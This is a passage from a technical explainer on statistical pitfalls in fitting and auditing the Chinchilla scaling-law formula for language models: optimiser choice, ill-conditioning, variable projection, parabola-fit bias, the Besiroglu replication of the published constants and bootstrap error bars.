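| beta | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |
| log E | -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 |
| log A | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 |
| log B | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 |

That makes 4,500 starting points. They run L-BFGS from each one, an optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients to choose each step. They keep the result with the lowest objective and check that its starting point was not at the edge of the grid, because a best starting point at the edge would suggest the grid is too narrow.

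The Huber losses should be summed rather than averaged, unless the stopping tolerances are tightened to match. The slope of the Huber loss never exceeds delta, so an averaged objective is nearly flat and the optimiser may stop too early, as it did in the 2022 fit. The gradients should come from exact formulas or automatic differentiation, because estimating them from small differences in the objective adds error where the objective is flattest.

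Starting a fit only from another paper's constants is risky because, as Li and colleagues warn, most optimisers in practice move the constants only a short way. A fit that starts from the Chinchilla values will therefore tend to end near them. Videau and colleagues restart L-BFGS 2,000 times, and report that CMA-ES, a gradient-free method that samples and selects candidate solutions, fits equally well with less tuning.

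Even a full grid doesn't guarantee the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a search that guarantees finding the best fit in a chosen region, to within a chosen tolerance. They rewrite the formula so that raising any of its five constants can only raise the predicted losses. The search divides the region into boxes, each of which is a range for every constant. Setting all the constants in a box to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction for every run, and setting them to their highest gives the highest. These two predictions put a lower limit on the objective anywhere in the box. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot contain a better fit than the best found so far and splits the others, until no remaining box could improve on that fit by more than the tolerance.

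They used this search to check the standard procedure, with five starting values per constant, on four published sets of runs. The standard procedure's objective was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. On the runs for Meta's Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points led to a better fit than one of 3,125, because the two grids had different points. Repeating a fit on a shifted grid is therefore worthwhile, even if the first grid was dense.

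### Why the problem is ill-conditioned

A fitting problem is ill-conditioned when some combinations of the constants barely affect the objective while others affect it strongly. The condition number is the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest around the minimum. Czech and colleagues calculated a condition number of 3.5 × 10^11 for the five constants in an example with noise-free data. Part of that comes from the units, since adding 1 to an A of 400 changes very little. Searching over log A and log B removes this part.

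The formula makes B and beta hard to estimate separately. A small increase in log B raises the predicted log loss by that increase times the data term's share of the loss. A small increase in beta lowers it by that increase times log D times the same share. Between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, log D only goes from 22.3 to 26.9, so the two effects are nearly proportional. Raising beta by 0.01 has almost the same effect as lowering log B by 0.25, and a small change in E can offset much of the remaining difference.

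For example, the table compares two sets of values for E, B and beta. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has E = 1.817, B = 2,085 and beta = 0.366. The alternative, chosen to match the refit's losses between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, has E = 1.757, B = 520 and beta = 0.30. The table omits the parameter term because it is the same in both.

| Tokens | Refit (nats) | Alternative (nats) | Difference |
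|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.182 | 3.034 | 0.148 |
| 5 billion | 2.405 | 2.397 | 0.008 |
| 30 billion | 2.122 | 2.131 | -0.009 |
| 500 billion | 1.926 | 1.918 | 0.008 |
| 50 trillion | 1.837 | 1.797 | 0.040 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.757 | 0.060 |

Within the sampled range, the losses predicted by the two sets of constants never differ by more than 0.009 nats. Czech and colleagues found that real runs scatter around a fitted curve by 0.01 to 0.05 nats. A few hundred runs can still show which set fits better, because random errors average out, but a small systematic error in the short or long runs could reverse the result. With an alpha of 0.348, the refit's beta gives an allocation exponent of 0.51 and the alternative's gives 0.46. If compute increases a thousandfold, the optimal model becomes 34.5 times as large under the first exponent and 24.5 times as large under the second.

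The losses predicted by the two sets differ most for very short runs, by 0.148 nats at half a billion tokens, so well-tuned short runs would help determine beta.

The same trade-off appears in the real data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses. When they put those runs back, E rose from 1.82 to 1.89, beta from 0.366 to 0.452 and B from 2,085 to 12,530. B is the value of the data term at a single token, far outside any experiment. At one billion tokens, the data term barely changes, from 1.06 nats without the five runs to 1.07 with them. Measuring D in billions of tokens and N in millions of parameters, as Czech and colleagues do, makes A and B much more stable and easier to compare.

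A and B can also trade off against each other. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, k, and alpha equals beta, the formula reduces to

L = E + (A + B/k^alpha)/N^alpha

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that when the exponents are merely close, the condition number for A and B grows as 1/(alpha - beta)².

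They also give a check to run before training, for designs that train every model size at the same set of ratios. The check uses the value of k^(-beta) for each planned ratio k, with beta taken from earlier work. To keep the condition number for A and B below about 100, the variance of these values should be at least (1 + m)²/100, where m is the mean of their squares. With a beta of 0.28, ratios of 20 and 200 narrowly fail, because their variance is 0.011 and the required minimum is 0.013. Ratios of 5 and 200 pass easily, with a variance of 0.042 and a minimum of 0.015. Of the 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues checked, 13 failed, most by less than a factor of four. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed comfortably.

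### Variable projection

Once alpha and beta have fixed values, N^(-alpha) and D^(-beta) are just known numbers for each run, and the formula is linear in E, A and B. Ordinary linear regression then finds the best E, A and B directly, without starting points or local minima. Only alpha and beta need a nonlinear search. Statisticians call this approach variable projection, and Czech and colleagues apply it to the Chinchilla formula as follows:

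1. Lay out a grid of 32 values of alpha and 32 values of beta, between 0 and 1.
2. For each pair, calculate N^(-alpha) and D^(-beta) for every run. Find the E, A and B, none of them negative, that give the smallest sum of squared errors in the loss.
3. Starting from the best pair, refine alpha and beta with Nelder–Mead, an optimiser that needs no gradients. Repeat the regression at every pair it tries.
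4. Solve for E, A and B once more at the final alpha and beta.

A faster version allows negative values and uses L-BFGS with exact gradients. If r is a run's measured loss minus its predicted loss, the derivative of the sum of squares with respect to alpha is the sum over runs of 2A r N^(-alpha) log N. The derivative with respect to beta has the same form, with B, D and beta replacing A, N and alpha.

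In the example with a condition number of 3.5 × 10^11, searching over only alpha and beta reduced it to about 11. A grid of 1,024 points also allows 32 values per constant when the search covers two constants, but only four when it covers all five.

Czech and colleagues first tested the method on noise-free losses, with three sets of constants and 20 sampling ranges. Variable projection recovered all five constants to within about 10^-7 percent. The five-constant search recovered them to within about 10^-5 percent with exact gradients and 10^-3 percent with estimated gradients. All of these errors are negligible compared with the noise in real losses.

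The tests with noise are more informative. They used very unequal exponents (0.465 and 0.155), sampling grids that drifted off centre, and 8 to 128 runs per fit. They included 9,216 fits per method.

| Method | Largest error in the allocation exponent a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas (Approach 2) | 716% |
| Five constants, one random start | 296% |
| Five constants, grid of starts, squared error in the loss | 74% |
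| Five constants, grid of starts, log-sum-exp form | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

Variable projection typically had about the same error as the five-constant search with a grid of starts, so its main advantage is avoiding occasional bad fits. The noise was high, at 0.05 to 0.2 nats, and the gaps between methods would probably be smaller with realistic noise.

Variable projection makes the minimum easier to find but adds no information about the constants, so two sets that fit almost equally well, as in the table above, still do. It also relies on squared errors in the loss, because a single linear regression no longer gives E, A and B if the fit uses logs or the Huber loss. Squared errors are sensitive to outliers, so the analyst has to decide before the fit whether to keep runs like the five that Besiroglu and colleagues left out. A reasonable routine is to use variable projection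 to find good values, then start the log-Huber fit from them as well as from the grid. If the two fits disagree, a few runs with large errors are the likely cause.

### Biases of the parabola method

Approach 2, which fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve, avoids nonlinear optimisation altogether. Its weakness is that an IsoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola. Let w be log(N/N_opt), and let P and Q be the parameter and data terms at the optimum, where alpha P = beta Q. Along the curve, the loss is

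L = E + P e^(-alpha w) + Q e^(beta w)

Expanding this around w = 0 gives a squared term, ½ alpha P (alpha + beta) w², and a cubic term, (1/6) alpha P (beta² - alpha²) w³. A parabola can't follow the cubic term, which makes the curve steeper on one side than on the other. When the sampled sizes are spread evenly around the optimum, the fitted minimum moves by about

(alpha - beta)/6 × (mean of w⁴)/(mean of w²)

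in log N. If alpha and beta are equal, the curve is symmetric and the error is zero. In a noise-free test with both exponents at 0.31, Czech and colleagues recovered the exponent and the intercept almost perfectly.

If the exponents differ, the shift is the same at every budget because P cancels out. All the estimated model sizes are then wrong by the same factor, so the allocation exponent is still correct but the intercept of the power law is biased. With Chinchilla's exponents and 15 model sizes from an eighth to eight times the optimum, the expression above gives a token count 2.9% too low. This matches the simulation in the web version of the study, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, where the parabolas gave 3.92 trillion tokens at 10^24 FLOPs and the true optimum was 4.04 trillion.

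Researchers don't know the optimum in advance, so real grids are often off centre. Open Athena simulated grids centred on three times the optimal number of tokens, and grids whose centre drifted from the optimum at the lowest budget to three times the optimum at the highest. These are the errors in the predicted number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs, using Chinchilla's constants and noise-free data:

| Range around the centre | Centred | Three times too high | Drifting to three times too high |
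|---|---|---|---|
| Half to double | -0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| A quarter to 4 times | -1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| An eighth to 8 times | -2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| A sixteenth to 16 times | -5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

A constant offset biases only the intercept, but a drifting centre also biases the exponent, even if alpha and beta are equal. The resulting error grows with the distance extrapolated. Widening the grid reduces the off-centre error but increases the error from unequal exponents, so no single width removes both. The error in the last row is near zero only because two errors happen to cancel.

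Errors of a few percent in the token count hardly matter, because the loss is nearly flat near the optimum. But Czech and colleagues found that for the published Llama 3 runs, the parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the formula when both were extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs used for the largest Llama 3 model. If the direct fit is right, training on that many tokens wastes 6.5% of the compute, which they value at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

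The biases in the table explain little of that gap. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3 with a narrow, drifting grid, the waste was only 0.2%, because Llama 3's two exponents are nearly equal. Most of the gap disappeared after they removed points far to one side of the minimum and budgets whose curves were too flat to locate a minimum. This suggests that poorly placed runs distorted the parabola fits.

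The parabola method is also less efficient than a direct fit. Even with equal exponents and centred grids, its exponent estimates had about eight times the variance, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs for the same precision. However, all of these simulations drew their losses from the Chinchilla formula, which favours methods that fit that formula. The parabola method doesn't assume that the two terms add, so it remains a useful check on a direct fit.

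### Checking residuals and refitting subsets

A residual is the measured loss minus the predicted loss. Plotting residuals against N, D, compute and tokens per parameter reveals some of these failures, but others appear only after refitting the formula to part of the data.

| Problem | Residuals | Refits |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser stopped early | Off zero on average, or trending with N or D | Constants stay close to their starting values |
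| E, B and beta trade off | No clear pattern | All three rise or fall together, while predictions within the range hold |
| All runs share one ratio of tokens to parameters | Small at that ratio, large at others | A and B change in opposite directions |
| Parabolas with unequal exponents | The same S-shape at every budget | Best sizes shift when the outermost sizes are dropped, but a does not |
| Parabolas with a drifting centre | More points on one side of the minimum as budgets rise | a changes after trimming each curve evenly around its minimum |
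| Model size and data interact | Opposite signs in neighbouring corners of the N–D grid | Constants depend on which corners are included |

Videau and colleagues found the corner pattern when they fitted the Chinchilla formula to a large grid of runs. The errors were small in the middle of the grid and reached several percent where N and D were most out of balance. The average error can hide this pattern because positive errors in some corners cancel negative errors in others.

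Refits can be hard to interpret when each uses few runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted a constant plus a power law in D separately for each model size in the reconstructed Chinchilla data. Beta was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41, compared with 0.367 in the joint fit. The paper takes this as a sign that beta varies with N. But each fit also had its own constant and B, and the trade-off between these and beta could produce much of the spread even if beta were the same throughout. A better test would fit the data with one shared beta and with separate betas, then compare how well each version predicts held-out runs.

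Hoffmann and colleagues refitted their own results in a similar way. They took the lowest losses at each compute budget, split them into thirds by budget, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to each third. The lines had different slopes, and this curvature suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than their power laws predicted. They did not include the curvature in their forecasts.

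## Checking the published fit and its error bars

Other constants fit Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs better than the ones they published, and their published error bar for the allocation exponent was about 50 times too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, showed this in 2024 without access to the original data. Their replication is a good example of how to audit a fit.

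### Warning signs in the paper

The 2022 paper already contained some of the evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted each approach to resampled data and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the allocation exponent a. The range was 0.462 to 0.534 for Approach 2 and 0.454 to 0.455 for Approach 3, the parametric fit. A parametric fit is more efficient, with an eighth of the variance in simulations by Czech and colleagues. That would make the range for Approach 3 about a third as wide as the range for Approach 2, but the published range was about a seventieth as wide.

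The range for b, the exponent for tokens, was 0.542 to 0.543. But in Approach 3, a and b sum to 1 by definition, so the range for a implies that b lies between 0.545 and 0.546.

Approach 3 also recommended smaller models than the other two. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this to the low weight the fit gives to low-compute runs and to the curvature at large budgets, but the disagreement disappears in a refit that uses the same Huber loss and runs the optimiser to convergence.

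### Reading the runs off a figure

Hoffmann and colleagues published a scatter plot rather than a table of losses. Each point's position gives a run's compute and model size, and its colour gives the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the plot to SVG, a text format that lists the coordinates and colour of every shape, and recovered 245 runs. They used the axis labels to turn positions into FLOPs and parameters, and the colour bar to turn colours into losses. The number of tokens follows from D = C/(6N).

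The colour bar limits the precision of the losses. It covers losses from 2 to 5 on a logarithmic scale with 256 colours, so neighbouring colours represent losses about 0.36% apart, or 0.007 nats at a loss of 2. Rounding to the nearest colour can change a loss by up to 0.18%, which is more than the Huber threshold of 0.1%.

The model-size axis has no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the centre of each label marks its value. If every label sat slightly too high, each N would be wrong by the same factor, because the axis is logarithmic, and each D by the inverse factor. The fitted values of A and B would change to compensate, leaving the exponents unchanged.

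Five of the runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. They used about 10^19 FLOPs and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which implies roughly 2 billion parameters or more and at most about 0.8 billion tokens. The Chinchilla paper, however, gives 5 billion tokens as the low end of its range. Nobody has explained the high losses. The formula fits these runs badly, so Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit and put an analysis that includes them in an appendix. Excluding runs after seeing their losses can bias a fit, so it is important to publish both versions.

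### The corrected constants

Besiroglu and colleagues used the same objective and grid of starting points as the 2022 paper. They also found more precise values of the published constants in the comments of that paper's source file. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Constant | Published, unrounded | Refit to 240 runs | Refit to all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
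| A | 406.4 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| alpha | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| beta | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| a, from the exponents | 0.456 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.567 (0.03) |

Alpha barely changes in the refit to 240 runs, but E and beta each rise by about four standard errors. B becomes five times as large, yet the change is only 1.3 standard errors.

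Besiroglu and colleagues tested all five constants together, using the covariance of their resampled fits, because testing them one at a time ignores the trade-offs between them and understates the disagreement. They got a p-value below 10^-48. A value that small shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on a normal approximation far into the tail, but the test clearly rejects the published constants.

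They also compared how well each set of constants fits the runs. They turned the Huber loss into a probability distribution for the errors, estimated its width from the data and calculated the log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit.

| Constants | 240 runs | 245 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 562 | 532 |
| Published, unrounded | 838 | 714 |
| Refit | 880 | 758 |

Rounding accounts for 276 points of the 318-point gap between the rounded constants and the refit to 240 runs. The remaining 42 points are far more than chance would produce (p ≈ 10^-16).

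### Rounding and early stopping

The paper rounds beta from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this makes the data term 13% too large (a factor of D^0.0049), which adds 0.04 nats to the predicted loss. For a model with a billion parameters, rounding alpha and E cancels about a quarter of this, but the prediction is still 0.03 nats too high, and the prediction errors no longer centre on zero.

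Exponents need more digits than their standard errors suggest. A small error in beta changes the data term by a fraction of about that error times the natural log of D. Keeping the data term accurate to 1% at a trillion tokens therefore requires beta to within 0.0004, for which four decimal places are enough.

The rest of the gap arose because the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum, as Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

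For example, the version of L-BFGS in the scientific library SciPy stops by default once no component of the gradient exceeds 0.00001. Suppose the data term makes up 15% of each run's loss. Each run then contributes at most 0.00015 to the gradient for log B. If predictions are too high for 53% of the runs and too low for the other 47%, the contributions mostly cancel and their average is 0.000009, so the search stops. If the contributions from 400 runs were summed instead, the total would be 0.0036 and the search would continue.

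Czech and colleagues point out that an optimiser can meet its stopping rule by making progress in the steep directions while the flat ones are still unresolved. This fits the table, where the constants furthest off are E, B and beta, which trade off against one another.

### How the interval became so narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their ranges by refitting 100 samples, each containing 80% of the data. In Approach 3, these refits stopped early too. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so every sample gave nearly the same answer. The resulting range of 0.454 to 0.455 doesn't include 0.456, the value of a that follows from the unrounded exponents.

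When Besiroglu and colleagues ran each refit to convergence, the standard error of a was 0.018. If the estimates are roughly normal, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to either side, so its width is 0.046, which they round to 0.05. That is 50 times the published width of 0.001. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would require 50², or 2,500, times the 240 runs in the refit, which is 600,000. Without the rounding, it would require about half a million. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500 runs.

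Drawing 80% of the data can also cause a smaller error. If the draws are without replacement, any two samples share most of their runs, and the spread of the refits is only half the true standard error. The 2022 paper doesn't specify whether it drew with replacement, but this could explain error bars that are too narrow by a factor of two at most.

### What the correction changes

The table breaks down Chinchilla's predicted loss under each set of constants, using its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The last column gives the best number of tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute budget, calculated from the same constants.

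| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Total | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 | 59 |
| Refit to 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 | 18 |
| Refit to all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.01 | 6 |

The unrounded constants and the main refit give total losses for Chinchilla within 0.05 nats of each other, but the refit moves about half of the data term into E. With the published constants, Chinchilla's data term is larger than its parameter term. The two terms are almost equal in the refit, and extra compute would lower the loss by about the same amount whether it was used for more parameters or more tokens.

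Besiroglu and colleagues report a recommended ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for the published fit and about 20 for their refit. The published fit's ratio rises with compute, from 59 at Chinchilla's budget to 70 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOPs. The refit's ratio agrees with Approaches 1 and 2 and with the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. It is much less certain at larger scales, with an 80% interval of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOPs.

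The five excluded runs affect the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters more than the replication suggests. Its appendix reports a best ratio of 25.6 and an a of 0.512 with those runs included. But the exponents printed beside those values, 0.345 and 0.452, give an a of 0.567, and the full set of constants gives a ratio of 25.6 only at about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. At Chinchilla's budget, the constants give a ratio of about 6, as does the least-squares fit that Czech and colleagues made to the runs below 10^21 FLOPs. The estimate of 6 is weak because beta has a standard error of 0.05 in the refit to all 245 runs, but the agreement with 20 tokens per parameter depends on leaving out the five runs.

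Other researchers had built on the published constants. In a summary of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues list several uses that may need revising:

- Sardana and colleagues' analysis of how long to train a model that will serve many users.
- Estimates by Faiz and colleagues of the trade-off between a model's carbon footprint and its loss.
- A widely read blog post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, which argued that developers might run out of training text.
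- Some of Epoch AI's own work, including an upper bound on the compute needed to automate research.

The choice of constants matters most for results that depend on how much more text would help. For a model trained like Chinchilla, unlimited text would lower the predicted loss by 0.14 nats under the published constants and by 0.08 under the refit.

### A second recovery from the figures

Errors in reading the colours could have widened the replication's interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested this with another plot from the 2022 paper, which shows the IsoFLOP runs with loss on the vertical axis. Their software reads each point's coordinates directly from the PDF and typically recovers values to three or four significant figures. It checks the recovered data by redrawing the figure from them and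 comparing the drawing instructions with the originals.

Sun and Xiao recovered 115 runs with more precise losses and refitted the formula. They estimated a at about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, almost the same as in the replication. Colour rounding therefore isn't the reason for the wide interval. However, with half as many runs as the replication, their interval should have been about 1.4 times as wide, so the close match is partly a coincidence. The more precise losses, a different selection of runs and the 2022 paper's resampling method could each have narrowed it. Both recoveries come from the same experiment, so they confirm the analysis of those runs but not the runs themselves.

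Sun and Xiao reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the constants of the full fit (a warm start) instead of repeating the search. They suggest this as an innocent explanation for the published interval. As in the early-stopping explanation, the refits would stay close to where they began. But a warm start doesn't distort the interval if the optimiser runs to convergence and there is no better minimum elsewhere. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid of starting points in their resampled fits, and still got a wide interval.

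Early stopping explains what happened in 2022 better than warm starts do. An original author confirmed it, and it also accounts for the wrong constants, whereas warm starts from a converged fit would have produced a narrow interval around the right values. Both may have contributed, since an optimiser that stops early is even less likely to move away from a warm start.

### How to bootstrap the fit

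A bootstrap estimates how much the constants would vary if someone repeated the experiment with a new set of runs. It treats the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that the researchers could have made. For the Chinchilla formula, a sound procedure is:

1. Choose the objective and the rule for excluding runs, and keep both fixed throughout.
2. Fit all the data from a full grid of starting points. Tighten the stopping tolerances and check that the constants don't change.
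3. Draw as many runs as the dataset contains, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all. If one training run supplies several losses, draw the run as a whole, because its errors are related.
4. Refit each sample to convergence from several starting points. The full-data constants can be one of them, but others should be far away.
5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 samples. With only 100, just ten refits lie beyond each end of an 80% interval, so the ends are imprecise.
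6. For each refit, calculate the quantity of interest, such as a, the best ratio of tokens to parameters or a predicted loss. Take the percentiles of those values.

Step 6 matters because the errors in the constants are strongly correlated. In the refit to 240 runs, the standard error of B is 62% of its value, and raising beta by one standard error of 0.02, with B fixed, would cut Chinchilla's data term by 43%. The errors in B and beta largely cancel in the data term, so treating them as independent would make it look almost unknown. Calculating the data term separately for each refit preserves the correlation.

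Percentiles are also safer than standard errors for constants whose estimates are skewed. In the refit to all 245 runs, B is 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so a symmetric interval would include large negative values, which make no sense for B. It is better to report the logarithm of B.

Fitting one resampled dataset from two distant starting points and comparing the results would have exposed the 2022 problem. If the constants differ noticeably, the optimiser has stopped early or found different local minima, and the confidence interval can't be trusted.

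### What resampling leaves out

A bootstrap over runs measures only the uncertainty that comes from which runs are in the dataset. An error that affects every run, or a choice the analyst makes once, is the same in every sample and doesn't widen the interval.

| Source of variation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Resampling the 240 runs | Standard error of 0.02 in beta |
| Putting the five excluded runs back | Beta rises from 0.366 to 0.452 |
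| Changing the error measure, on the runs below 10^21 FLOPs | Beta between 0.408 and 0.459 |
| Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters for every model | Alpha between 0.199 and 0.481 |

For beta, including five runs changes the estimate by more than four of the bootstrap's standard errors. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately tested extreme shifts in parameter count, but smaller errors matter too if they vary with model size. When the team stretched the range of model sizes around its middle, alpha fell in inverse proportion to the stretch. If the count were about 15% too low for the smallest models and 15% too high for the largest, alpha would fall by about 0.017, nearly one standard error. Random errors in the counts widened the bootstrap intervals, so the intervals reflect them, but they also lowered alpha slightly, and resampling can't correct that bias.

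Different constants can also fit the same data almost equally well. A bootstrap captures some of this uncertainty, because small changes in the data shift the best fit, but it keeps only one fit per sample. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead searched for all fits at least as good as the standard one and compared their predictions at 300 times the largest training compute. On four published sets of runs, the most extreme predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

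Those factors probably overstate the ambiguity in the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei minimised the averaged Huber loss with SciPy's default settings, the combination that can stop early, and many other fits can match or beat a poor standard fit. Better optimisation doesn't eliminate the problem, though. In a synthetic example they designed to be ambiguous, two fits within about 1% of the lowest possible objective predicted compute values that differed 75-fold.

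The final loss also varies by chance, since it depends on the starting parameters and the order of the text. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that each loss in these datasets comes from a single run. The bootstrap includes this noise in the scatter around the curve, but can't separate it from errors in the formula. Repeating a few runs with different random seeds would separate them. If the repeated runs differ by 0.005 nats while the formula misses their average by 0.03 nats, more runs of the same kind will narrow the interval without making the formula fit any better.

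## Testing whether the exponents hold across data, architectures and optimisers

Researchers have compared scaling exponents across many kinds of text, model and optimiser, but they often compared only the allocation exponent a. Even if a is stable, alpha and beta may not be. If alpha and beta are both 0.34, a is one half and the reducible loss falls with compute as C^-0.17. If both are 0.17, a is still one half, but the reducible loss falls only as C^-0.085. Halving the reducible loss takes 59 times the compute with the higher exponents and about 3,500 times with the lower ones.

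The allocation exponent fixes only the ratio of the two exponents, beta/alpha = a/(1 - a). Recovering both takes a second number, the exponent g = alpha beta/(alpha + beta) at which the reducible loss falls with compute. Then

alpha = g/a and beta = g/(1 - a).

Researchers can measure a without knowing E, because E doesn't change which model size has the lowest loss on an IsoFLOP curve. Measuring g is harder because it describes the loss minus E, and, as Videau and colleagues also warn, E trades off against the other constants when the formula is fitted.

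The exponents depend on the method even when the runs are the same. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* analysed the reconstructed Chinchilla runs in two ways. Fitting the formula gave alpha = 0.347 and beta = 0.367, and therefore g = 0.178 and a = 0.513. The paper's own method gave g = 0.16 and a = 0.482, which imply alpha = 0.33 and beta = 0.31. A difference of 0.05 in beta between two studies could therefore come from the analysis alone.

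### Training text

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their IsoFLOP analysis on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on code from GitHub. They used the same tokeniser as in their main experiments and four compute budgets for each dataset. The allocation exponent was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on GitHub, and they concluded that their results don't depend on the dataset as long as training stays within one pass over it.

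That conclusion applies only to the exponent a. In the paper's main experiment, the same method used nine compute budgets and gave an 80% range of 0.462 to 0.534 for a, so the comparison between datasets, which used only four, can't distinguish 0.50 from 0.53. The paper doesn't report alpha or beta for either dataset, so its results also don't show whether the reducible loss falls faster on code than on web pages.

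The Chinese company DeepSeek also measured a for its 2024 model family, DeepSeek LLM. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), the company trained ten configurations at each of eight budgets, from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and found

M = 0.1715 C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 C^0.4757.

M must be the compute per token, roughly 6N, because multiplying the two equations gives MD = C. The overview instead describes M as the model size without embeddings. Over the range of budgets, the equations give a best model size of about 23 million to 1.6 billion parameters, with 0.7 billion to 32 billion tokens. Compute per token includes attention, whose share shrinks as models grow, so the exponent for N itself would be slightly above 0.524.

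DeepSeek's researchers suggested that differences in training text could help explain why Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. disagreed. Text is unlikely to be the main cause, because Porian et al. removed most of the disagreement on each of two web corpora without changing the text.

The largest study of text quality is *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026). Ardalani, Kang and colleagues made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by filtering the pages or having a language model rewrite them. For each dataset, they trained over 100 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. They concluded that changes to the text shift both exponents. The table shows some of their fits. The filters are cumulative, except the last two, which each start from the text with garbled pages removed.

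| Training text | alpha | beta | E | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Offensive pages also removed | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Garbled pages also removed | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Only pages with a high PageRank | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Common Crawl, as a baseline for rewritten text | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.42 | 0.46 |

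Across the five filtered datasets, a ranges from 0.30 to 0.48 but g only from 0.10 to 0.13, so the allocation changes while the overall rate of improvement hardly does. This is the reverse of the example with exponents of 0.34 and 0.17. At the compute budget of Llama 3.1's largest model, the fits recommend ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of up to 182. That budget is about 4,000 times the compute needed to train the study's largest model for the study's longest training duration.

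The values of E are hard to believe. An E of 0.05 nats would mean that an ideal predictor typically gives the next token a probability of 95%. The axis in the plots of E for each evaluation text extends down to 10^-45, which suggests that some fits pushed E to nearly zero. Setting E too low makes the exponents too small, as happened when Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without a constant. The table is consistent with this explanation, since beta is between 0.16 and 0.23 where E is at most 0.50, and 0.32 where E is 1.42.

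The predicted losses are also suspicious. The constants fitted to the text without garbled pages give a loss of about 10 for a billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens. The Chinchilla refit gives 2.6 nats for the same model and data size, and uniform guessing over 50,257 tokens gives 10.8 nats. Either the loss is in a different unit or the formula describes these runs poorly. A different unit would rescale A, B and E but leave the exponents unchanged.

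Ardalani and colleagues also found strong rank correlations between A and alpha (0.88 to 0.93) and between B and beta (0.96 to 0.97). Fitting errors produce such correlations, but so do real differences in the exponents, because A is the value of the parameter term for a model with one parameter. If two datasets have the same parameter term at a billion parameters but their true alphas differ by 0.1, their values of A differ eightfold. Comparing the parameter terms and their error bars at a model size within the experiment's range would be more informative.

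The team also scored the same models on about 20 other kinds of text. If alpha and beta were properties of the training data, they should rank the datasets similarly on each evaluation text. The average rank correlation was only 0.46 for alpha and 0.32 for beta for filtered data, compared with 0.76 and 0.91 for rewritten data. The results for rewritten data are therefore more credible, but a badly tuned run would affect every evaluation similarly because they all use the same trained models.

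In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) found a simpler pattern when they measured the loss of one set of models on four web corpora. Switching corpora changed every model's loss by roughly the same amount. A constant shift changes only E, so alpha and beta would be the same on all four. Ardalani and colleagues used much more varied evaluation texts, including code, court opinions and film subtitles, which could explain why their results differed.

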